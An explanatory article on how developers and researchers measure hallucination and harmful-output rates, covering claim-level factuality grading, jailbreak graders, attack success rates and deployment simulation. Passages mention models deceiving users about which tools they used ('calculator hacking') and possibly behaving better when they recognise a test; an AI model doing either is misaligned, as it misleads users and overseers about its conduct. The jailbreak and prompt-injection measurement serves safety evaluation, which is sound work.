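Wrong reference answers especially distort a hallucination rate that leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model answers every question correctly on a test in which 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Its measured accuracy is 97%, close to the true 100%. But its measured hallucination rate is 100%, because it never abstains and the only answers counted are the 3% wrongly marked incorrect. As models improve, wrong reference answers account for a growing share of measured errors.

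### How developers report the results

Recent system cards from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, usually break the answers down by grade. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% of an internal set of hard questions right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Readers can calculate any of the rates from these figures. For example, AA-Omniscience's formula gives a hallucination rate of about 68%.

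Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports results on four closed-book tests, including SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5 had a much higher net score than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on all four, but Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers on three of them. Opus 4.8 had improved on its predecessors mainly by abstaining, whereas Mythos 5 improved by answering more questions correctly.

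The same difference appeared outside the closed-book tests. When a request referred to something that wasn't there, such as a missing attachment, Opus 4.8 avoided inventing it 91% of the time and Mythos 5 82% of the time. Anthropic connects the two results, describing Mythos 5 as more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports results only for the public questions from AA-Omniscience. The model had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the 100-point scale, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A net score can hide such a change. If a model attempts ten more questions and gets five right, its score stays the same, but its users receive five more false answers.

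OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reported accuracy alongside a "hallucination rate", which there meant the share of all questions answered incorrectly. On SimpleQA, that rate was 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Under AA-Omniscience's formula, the same answers would give rates of about 99% and 33%.

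## How is hallucination measured in long answers and in answers drawn from documents?

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so researchers usually split it into separate claims and grade each one. If a biography contains 40 statements and 3 are false, marking the whole biography "incorrect" would give it the same grade as one in which every statement is false.

### Grading an answer claim by claim

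Suppose a user asks about Marie Curie and a model replies: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911. She remains an inspiration to scientists everywhere." The second sentence is false, because she won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911.

The tester first splits the reply into claims, usually with the help of a language model. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "She won" becomes "Marie Curie won". The tester then drops claims that nobody could check, such as a remark about inspiration. Marking them correct would increase the total number of claims and make the model look more accurate.

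The next step is to find evidence to check each claim against. A fixed source such as Wikipedia makes the test easy to repeat, but it leaves out many true details. A web search covers more, but its results change over time and some of the pages are wrong. The grader compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or neither. Many tests merge the last two labels into "not supported", so a true claim counts as an error if the evidence doesn't cover it.

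Finally, the tester combines the labels. Suppose one answer has 2 claims, 1 of them false, and another has 18 claims, all true. Pooling the claims gives an error rate of 1 in 20, or 5%. Averaging the two answers' error rates, 50% and 0%, gives 25%.

The way the tester splits an answer into claims can also change the error rate, even when everyone agrees on the facts. With one claim per sentence, one of the two claims in the reply about Curie is false, so the error rate is 50%. If the tester counts her birthplace and birth year as separate claims, the rate is 33%. If the tester also splits the false sentence into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911", every claim is true and the rate falls to zero, although the reply gives the wrong date for the physics prize.

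Two claim-level rates are therefore comparable only if the same splitter divided both sets of answers into claims. Even then, the rates may differ because one model writes denser sentences than the other.

### Why precision is not enough

The best-known early version of this method is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They asked models for biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" and checked the facts against Wikipedia. An answer's score is its precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. (A grader's precision is the share of its flags that are correct.) A model's score is the average over the people it wrote about, leaving out those it declined to describe. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%.

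A model can score high on precision by saying very little. If it answers every request for a biography with a single true sentence, such as "She was a scientist", it could score 100%. Similarly, a validator that deletes every sentence it can't confirm will probably raise precision, but it may leave the user with an incomplete answer. To detect this, testers also need to measure recall, meaning how much of the wanted information the answer contains.

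Recall is hard to define for an open question, because nobody has a complete list of the true things one could say about Marie Curie. In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind got around this by choosing a target number of claims, K. Their test set, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, its score is:

```
precision    = S / (S + N)
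recall at K  = min(S / K, 1)
F1@K         = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. With K set to 64, an answer with five claims, all true, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.08, so its F1@64 is about 0.14. An answer with 60 true claims and 10 false ones scores 0.90.

Wei and colleagues reported results for K = 64 and K = 178, the median and maximum number of facts in the answers they studied. The choice of K can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gives 64 true claims and no false ones, while model B gives 150 true and 30 false. A scores higher at K = 64 (1.00 to 0.91), but B scores higher at K = 178 (0.84 to 0.53). A reader who wanted a short, reliable summary would prefer A whatever the value of K. The measure also gives a trivial true claim as much credit as an essential one, so 64 facts about Curie's relatives would score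 as well as 64 facts about her work.

Wei and colleagues built SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, to grade the answers. It uses a language model to split each answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, discard the irrelevant ones and check each of the rest with several Google searches. SAFE's labels matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The team closely examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76, which suggests that the human labels were themselves unreliable.

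### Newer graders for the same prompts

Later work has kept much of this design and changed the grader. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims, so it can handle answers that mix facts with advice or opinion. Its successor, VeriFastScore (2025), uses one small model trained to extract and check all the claims in a single pass, which makes it several times faster than VeriScore.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that takes its prompts from FActScore and LongFact. One instance of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, lists the factual claims relevant to the prompt. Other instances receive the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the full answer. They check each claim on the web and mark it true, false or unsure. Having the full answer should help with cases like Curie's prize, because it shows that the physics prize and the date belong together.

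On this test gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without web browsing. Because o3 was also the grader, it might have overlooked some of its own mistakes, which would make the gap look smaller than it was. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI reported the share of claims that were wrong but no equivalent of F1@K, so a model gets no credit for a fuller answer.

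### Checking an answer against a document

When a model answers from a document, the tester doesn't need to search for evidence, only to check whether the document supports each claim. The usual method is entailment checking. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first would have to accept the second. A grader, often a small model trained on labelled pairs of texts, classifies each claim as entailed by the document, contradicted by it or neither.

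The broker's letter, for example, offers £1,240. It entails "the insurer will pay more than £1,000" and contradicts "the insurer will pay £1,850". It neither entails nor contradicts "the insurer will pay within 14 days". A faithfulness test should normally fail the last two claims.

Entailment is harder to check in long documents. A letter might state the value of the damage on page one and the policyholder's excess on page six, and confirming the final payment requires both. A grader that splits the letter into short passages and compares the stated payment with each one separately will find no passage that supports it, and will wrongly flag it as unsupported.

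Entailment checking, like precision, can reward answers that say too little. If a user asks which of two treatments a report recommends, the answer "The report discusses two treatments" is faithful but useless. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, released in December 2024, addresses this by grading in two stages. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (pieces of text, each about three-quarters of an English word) and a request that it must answer from the document alone. Graders first decide whether the answer adequately meets the request, and disqualify it if it doesn't. They then decide whether the document supports everything in the answer that needs support. The score is the share of answers that pass both stages.

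The original version used three language models from different developers as graders and averaged their verdicts, because models tend to favour their own answers. Google revised the benchmark in December 2025 and made it one of four parts of a larger suite. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score on the suite, but it scored about 69% on the grounding part, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 74%. The remaining 31% includes answers that failed because they didn't meet the request, so it isn't the hallucination rate. A tester should report the two kinds of failure separately, because a validator needs to respond to them differently.

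### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has published a ranking of models by hallucination rate since 2023. Each model summarises the same set of documents. A classifier trained by Vectara scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its source, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries, not claims, that count as hallucinations, so a summary flagged for one unsupported detail counts the same as one flagged for ten.

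The original documents were short, many of them news articles, and by 2025 the best models had rates around 1%. In November 2025 Vectara introduced a harder set of about 7,700 documents, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. GPT-5's rate rose from 1.4% on the old set to above 10% on the new one, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the new set was 13.6%. Smaller or simpler models did best, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 3.3%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the jump shows that a model's rate on short news articles is a poor guide to its rate on long contracts.

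It is less clear why models that reason at length did worse than some simpler ones. Vectara suggested that they may add their own inferences instead of keeping to the text. They may also write fuller summaries, which gives them more chances to make an error. Long documents are harder for the classifier as well as for the models, so part of the increase could be false alarms. Someone would have to check a sample of the flagged summaries by hand to separate these explanations.

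### How well automatic checks agree with people

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of automatic check on four datasets of dialogues and questions. The simplest count the words that an answer shares with its source or with a reference answer. Others compare meanings numerically or use a model trained to judge consistency. Another, Q², generates questions from the answer and checks whether the source gives the same replies. The team also tested Critic, an entailment classifier trained on dialogues, and GPT-4 as a grader, and built an ensemble that combined several of the scores.

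People had already labelled the responses in two of the datasets. Against those labels, GPT-4 had the highest average score, 0.74, followed by the ensemble at 0.72, Q² at 0.68 and Critic at 0.67. The trained consistency model averaged 0.50, about the same as guessing. Kulkarni and colleagues used one measure of agreement for GPT-4 and Critic and another for the rest, so the averages are only roughly comparable and the 0.02 gap between GPT-4 and the ensemble means little.

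The variation between datasets is more informative. Critic scored 0.83 on one group of dialogues and 0.49 on another, where it did slightly worse than chance. The ensemble ranged from 0.96 down to 0.42. GPT-4 stayed between 0.66 and 0.84, so its advantage was consistency more than a high peak. A developer who validated Critic on the first group of dialogues and then used it on the second would have had no warning that it had stopped working. (Some disagreements may also reflect mistakes in the human labels.)

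The checks also mostly disagreed with each other. The main exception was on two groups of dialogues, where the consistency model and a check based on similarity of meaning were right about the same responses more than 80% of the time. This agreement was misleading, because both checks had labelled every response a hallucination and most responses in those groups were hallucinations.

Kulkarni and colleagues then applied the checks to answers from 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Of the checks, only GPT-4 gave scores that improved consistently with model size on both datasets used for this part. The checks conflicted partly because they treated refusals differently. The Gemma models often declined to answer, and the similarity check scored these refusals low because they had little in common with the source text, while GPT-4 and Critic scored them well. Unless a tester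 decides in advance how to treat refusals, the result will depend on which check they use.

The checks agreed better on some broader comparisons. Most detected fewer hallucinations in models trained to follow instructions, and in answers produced by picking likely words rather than sampling at random. But the results for the 37 models aren't based on human labels, and the study didn't cover summaries. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the graders available now. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the older checks than for any particular modern grader.

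### Claim rates and response rates

A customer may care more about the chance that an answer contains a serious mistake than about the share of claims that are wrong. OpenAI published both figures for GPT-5. It collected prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse the web, and used a language model with web access to find major and minor errors in the answers. The first four columns of the table give OpenAI's published results. The last column is a calculation of how many answers would contain at least one wrong claim of any kind if errors were independent and every answer had the average number of claims.

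| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer | Answers with any incorrect claim, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 66% |

For gpt-5-thinking, an average answer has about 7.5 claims, since the 7.2 correct ones make up 95.5% of the total. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is then 1 − 0.955^7.5, or about 29%. This is about six times the published 4.8%, and the figures can differ this much for two main reasons.

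One difference is that the 4.5% includes minor errors, while the 4.8% counts only answers with at least one major error. If errors were independent and about one in seven were major, the two published figures would be consistent.

The other reason is that errors cluster. If the model confuses two people with the same name, nearly every claim in the answer may be wrong, but the answer still counts only once. Clustering would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap, though. An average answer from gpt-5-thinking contains about 0.34 wrong claims. If all of these were in 4.8% of the answers, each of those answers would have about seven wrong claims, which is nearly as many claims as a typical answer contains. Both reasons probably contribute, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much each does. The share of answers with any incorrect claim would have mostly settled that.

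The choice of rate also affects how large an improvement looks. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower rate of incorrect claims and 78% fewer answers with a major error. For gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%. Part of the gap between 26% and 44% may arise because gpt-5-main made fewer claims per answer, which left fewer chances for an error.

All of these figures depend on the grader. OpenAI asked people to assess claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to be better than people at spotting errors. But disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, unless the sample contained unusually many difficult claims. The check also couldn't detect factual claims that the grader had failed to extract. Comparisons between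 models are more reliable than the absolute rates, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on each model's answers.

### What OpenAI reports now

OpenAI used the same pair of measures for GPT-5.2. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for the model in each of five fields, including law, tax and current events, when it could browse. If this rate is the share of incorrect claims, as it was for GPT-5, long answers could still contain errors quite often. At a rate of 1%, an answer with 30 independent claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error.

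In 2026 the company switched to a harder set of prompts: conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, yet its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. (The 23% may really be a reduction in errors, since a 23% rise in accuracy is impossible for a model that was already right more than about 81% of the time.)

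A small increase in length can produce this pattern. Suppose an answer has 10 claims, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. It contains at least one error about 65% of the time. If the chance of error per claim falls by 23%, to 7.7%, but the answer grows to 13 claims, the figure is still about 65%. Whether users are better off depends on whether they wanted the three extra claims.

Since July 2026, the two main measures have both counted whole answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines them as the share of answers with any factual error and the share that repeat the specific error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the first measure and significantly better on the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses the same measures and reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when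 it spent little time reasoning. The test also appears in two OpenAI reports from October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

OpenAI warns that these aren't the rates that users experience, because the flagged conversations are unusually likely to produce hallucinations. The selection also makes models harder to compare, because users flagged the conversations after an earlier model had made a mistake in them. That model is at a disadvantage when OpenAI runs the same prompts again, and a new model could score better only because it makes mistakes elsewhere. The bias is likely to be strongest for the second measure, which checks for one particular old mistake. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, so the set probably contains few convincing falsehoods on subjects the users know nothing about.

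Without a count of claims, it is also hard to tell whether a model has become more accurate or just briefer. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made substantially fewer factual errors than the GPT-5.6 models they replaced. But on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, OpenAI found that Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's and Luna's about 35% shorter, and both models' scores fell. If Sol's answers to the flagged conversations shrank by as much, their shorter length alone could explain a large drop in errors. At a constant error rate of 5% per claim, cutting an answer from 10 claims to 5.5 lowers the chance of any error from 40% to 25%. Brevity is less of a concern for Astra, whose HealthBench answers were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

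## What counts as harmful output, and how is its rate measured?

Whether a text is harmful depends on what someone could do with it and on which harms the tester has decided to count. A grader can check a factual claim against a source, but has no such reference for harm. Most tests therefore measure a substitute that is easier to judge, such as whether the model refused, and the rate depends heavily on which substitute the tester chooses.

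Most tests also cover only harmful requests and report an attack success rate, which leaves out harm that nobody asked for. If the broker's assistant calls a policyholder a pathetic idiot when given an ordinary letter from an insurer, the rate doesn't include the insult because there was no attack. A broker who worries about insults needs to test the assistant on ordinary letters and use a grader that judges the reply itself.

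### Refusal, compliance and consequence

A grader can check whether the model refused a harmful request, whether it did what the request asked, or whether its reply could plausibly cause harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which these checks give different results. A user asks for fake news, and the model writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. The model hasn't refused, and it has arguably done what the user asked, but the headline is unlikely to mislead anyone.

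A reply might begin with an apology and then give the dangerous information anyway, so a grader that checks only for a refusal would miss the harm.

Common graders check for different things. The simplest, refusal matching, searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 judge whether the text is unsafe, usually against a fixed list of harms. The classifier from HarmBench, a 2024 test suite, comes closer to checking compliance, because it looks for an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. A general-purpose language model can also act as the grader, and its instructions determine what it checks. These range from a single line asking for a harm score from 1 to 5 to a long list of rules.

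Researchers often don't say which of these they mean to measure. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the grading model, and 23 gave none. Some papers did more than one of these. In most of the papers, the criterion came with a dataset or grader that someone else had built, perhaps for another purpose.

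### Eight graders, the same replies

Wan and colleagues tested how much the grader matters. They used two attack methods to send 520 harmful requests to two older Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and applied the same eight graders to every reply. The first author also labelled the 1,040 replies from one method by hand. Under the labelling rules, a reply to a request about weapons or hacking counted if it supplied steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the reply had to be plausibly harmful.

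The attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, according to the human labels. The graders' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. For the two models combined, there were 48 successes by the human labels, or 4.6%, and the table shows how four of the graders differed from those labels.

| Grader | Human-labelled successes missed | Extra replies flagged | Total flagged | Measured rate |
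|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 7 | 27 | 68 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 65 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 | 5.6% |

In this table, the rate from OpenAI Moderation, a safety classifier, is closest to the human rate, but only 13 of the 58 replies it flagged were among the 48 human-labelled successes. Its misses and extra flags nearly cancelled out, so comparing only the total rates would make it look like a fairly good grader.

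Overall agreement can be just as misleading. All eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies, or 89%, mostly because the model had plainly done nothing harmful. But they disagreed on 39 of the 48 replies that humans had labelled as successes.

The choice of grader also changed which model looked safer. The human labels showed little difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation gave rates of 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, and this difference was significant.

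The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 labelled successes, and 14 of those it missed were replies to requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation missed many of those too, because it has no category for misinformation. It also scored each reply without seeing the request, and it flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Flagging a refusal would do little damage in a validator, since the user wouldn't have received the information anyway, but in a grader it counts the model's safe behaviour as harm.

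Even with the same grader, the measured rate depends on where the tester sets the cutoff. One grader scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score, as some published papers do, gave 1.3%. Moving the cutoff made little difference for another grader, which used a scale from 0 to 10, because most of its scores were at one end or the other.

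These comparisons all depend on the judgement of one person, the first author. Another annotator or set of rules could have labelled some replies differently, so a "miss" in the table is only a disagreement with the first author. Wan and colleagues also point out that annotators can only check what they know about. A programmer can tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. The experiment was slightly unfair to Llama Guard 3, because its instructions left out the list of hazards they normally include.

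All eight graders found one attack method far more successful than the other, although their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A tester can probably trust almost any of them to detect a difference that large, but not to rank two models whose rates are a few points apart. Wan and colleagues advise researchers to state their criterion, check the grader against a small set of human labels, report the cutoff, and consider repeating comparisons with a second grader.

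### One attempt or many

Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the tester makes. A 1% chance of success per attempt can become a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 attempts. The single-attempt rate measures how often one try produces harmful output, while the 392-attempt rate measures how many harmful goals a very persistent person could achieve.

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent. Then:

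```
one attempt               = average of p over all requests
any success in K attempts = average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over all requests
```

Converting between the single-attempt rate and the rate over many attempts requires knowing how the chance of harmful output varies between requests. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of producing harmful output on every request, while model B always produces it on one request in 100 and never on the rest. Both have a single-attempt rate of 1%. With 392 attempts per request, A produces harmful output at least once on 98% of requests, while B's rate stays at 1%.

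Chouldechova and colleagues attributed the pattern in their Llama 2 experiment to a milder difference of this kind. Higher temperatures spread the chance of success across more requests, which raised the success rate over many attempts but not over a single attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked how much of an attack method's apparent success might come from the number of attempts. An earlier study had given each of 17 methods about 50 tries per request, but its baseline sent the plain request only once. On one Llama 2 model, the best method had a success rate of 0.88 and most of the others were below 0.6. When the researchers gave the plain requests 50 tries as well, the success rate was 0.83. The graders weren't identical, so these rates don't rank the methods exactly, but a baseline with one try was clearly the wrong comparison.

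Current reports use both kinds of rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from a security startup, gives the chance that a model's safeguards fail on a single attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 5.7% on requests for help with chemical weapons. The chance of at least one failure in 15 independent attempts could be anywhere from 5.7%, if the same few requests always got past the safeguards, to about 59%, if every request were equally likely to.

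In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how often malicious instructions planted in material the model reads succeed at least once in 15 attempts. They did so in 8.5% of cases for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% can't be meaningfully compared with Gemini's 5.7%, because both the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

The grader's mistakes also affect the result more when a test allows many attempts. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Suppose a model never gives unsafe help, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If those mistakes are independent, the model will appear to fail about 39% of tests that allow 50 attempts. OpenAI therefore warns that its results vary more when attackers have more tries.

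### "Harmful" requests that are harmless

An attack success rate measures harmful output only if complying with the requests would be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests, written to break the usage policies of major AI companies, and found many that any assistant could reasonably answer. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions on adult websites work.

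One test set had ten requests on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, clearly comply for two, and be borderline for the other seven. The study that introduced the set had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Much of that rate may come from the models answering acceptable questions.

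High compliance rates without any attack are a warning sign, because they could come from very unsafe models or from badly chosen requests. On the full set, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests as written, and with 80% or more in some categories. Reading a sample of the requests is usually a quick way to tell which explanation is right.

Harmless requests in a test can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless. Model A answers all 30 and complies with 5 of the 70 harmful ones, so its measured attack success rate is 35%. Model B refuses 20 of the harmless ones but complies with 15 of the harmful ones, so its rate is 25%. B looks safer, although it complied with three times as many harmful requests and was less useful.

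### Difficult cases and ordinary use

Even with well-chosen requests and a good grader, an attack success rate doesn't measure how often users will see harmful output in ordinary use, where most people aren't asking for anything harmful.

The main content tests in OpenAI's system cards fall somewhere between the two. The GPT-5.6 card describes "production benchmarks" made from challenging examples in real conversations. OpenAI introduced them because its earlier tests had become too easy, and built them around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well. The company warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It also runs the tests without the product's safeguards, so they measure the model's output rather than what reaches the user.

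Difficult cases make small differences between models easier to see, but the differences may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, in which a model played a realistic but adversarial user. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses on the subject in live online tests, and said it would investigate. The simulated users may have been too unlike real ones, or the online tests may have been too small to detect a change in such rare responses.

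### Forecasting harm from past conversations

Deployment simulation is OpenAI's more direct way to estimate prevalence before a release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company randomly sampled recent ChatGPT conversations with the older GPT-5.5 from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It removed the last reply from each conversation and had the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then checked the new replies against OpenAI's content policies.

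OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns (replies from the model) with GPT-5.6 Sol would break the policy on harassment. At ten million turns a day, that would be about 860 violations a day. OpenAI also compared the simulation with one for GPT-5.5. Only two categories changed significantly. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The significance test was lenient, since OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and didn't correct for testing several.

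To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had done. In the median category, the simulated rate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.2. An error of that size would put the harassment rate between about 7.2 and 10.3 per 100,000. But the check covered a model whose behaviour OpenAI already knew, so it doesn't include errors from changes in how people use the new model. The errors were larger in rarer categories, though OpenAI found this mostly consistent with chance.

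Forecasting how often a new model will misbehave is a harder test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. The misbehaviour included disallowed content and misleading conduct, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used.

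The simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where a content category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13, about the same as chance. Across 60 combinations of model and category, the simulation's forecasts and the real rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

The simulation did less well against the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, its estimate was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of 20 categories, and it was not more accurate overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which a developer can't know in advance.

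The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and live environments, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that, without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

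Simulated conversations also have the advantage of looking real to the model. In one experiment, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If models behave better when they recognise a test, traditional tests will underestimate harm.

The forecasts apply only to conversations like those in the sample. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests that came through other companies' software. An insurance broker whose assistant runs on OpenAI's models therefore can't assume that ChatGPT's harassment rate applies to its assistant. But the broker could use the same method on its own records by giving last month's letters to a new model and grading the replies.

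Researchers without access to private records can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, not much better than chance.

Rare events are a more serious problem for the method. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. A simulation is also likely to miss determined attackers, who are a tiny share of users but may cause much of the worst harm. Adversarial tests are still necessary for these cases, even though they give little information about how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

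Errors by the automatic grader also matter more when harmful output is rare. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000 would add about 10 false cases per 100,000, more than the forecast rate of harassment. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and it compares simulations of two models partly so that shared errors cancel out.

### Severity

A simple rate of harmful output gives a crude insult the same weight as usable instructions for a weapon. A model could therefore halve its rate by producing fewer insults, while remaining just as likely to produce output that could get people killed.

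StrongREJECT, a test that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, measures how useful a harmful answer is. A refusal scores zero. Otherwise, the grader rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1. This partly addresses the problem of replies that don't refuse but are useless, although a detailed but wholly unconvincing answer still scores 0.5. An average score can also hide the worst cases. If 100 answers average 0.1, ten might be fully usable and the other 90 useless, or all 100 might be slightly helpful.

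Another approach is to sort errors by severity and count each level separately. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, in which each flagged action was rated for severity. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol at level 3 or above. The flags were for actions by a coding agent, such as using privileged access without clear approval, but the same approach would work for text. The broker might record rude phrasing at level 1 and threats against a policyholder at level 4.

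A severity scale can also rate the jailbreak instead of the model's reply. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, how broadly the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use, much as security teams already score software flaws. Such a rating helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it doesn't measure the rate of harmful output because it doesn't estimate how often anyone will use the jailbreak.

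### Standard test suites

Standard suites give every model the same requests and the same grader, which removes some of the differences described above. HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) and StrongREJECT did this for jailbreaks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined HarmBench with four other tests and ran them on 24 models. It cited a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers and evaluators had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024.

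Fixed test sets become too easy as models improve. For its GPT-5.2 evaluation, OpenAI first removed from StrongREJECT every example on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. This makes the remaining differences easier to see, but it also raises the failure rate. If a model fails on 6 of 300 examples, its rate is 2%. Removing 240 examples that no model fails raises that rate to 6 in 60, or 10%, though the model hasn't changed.

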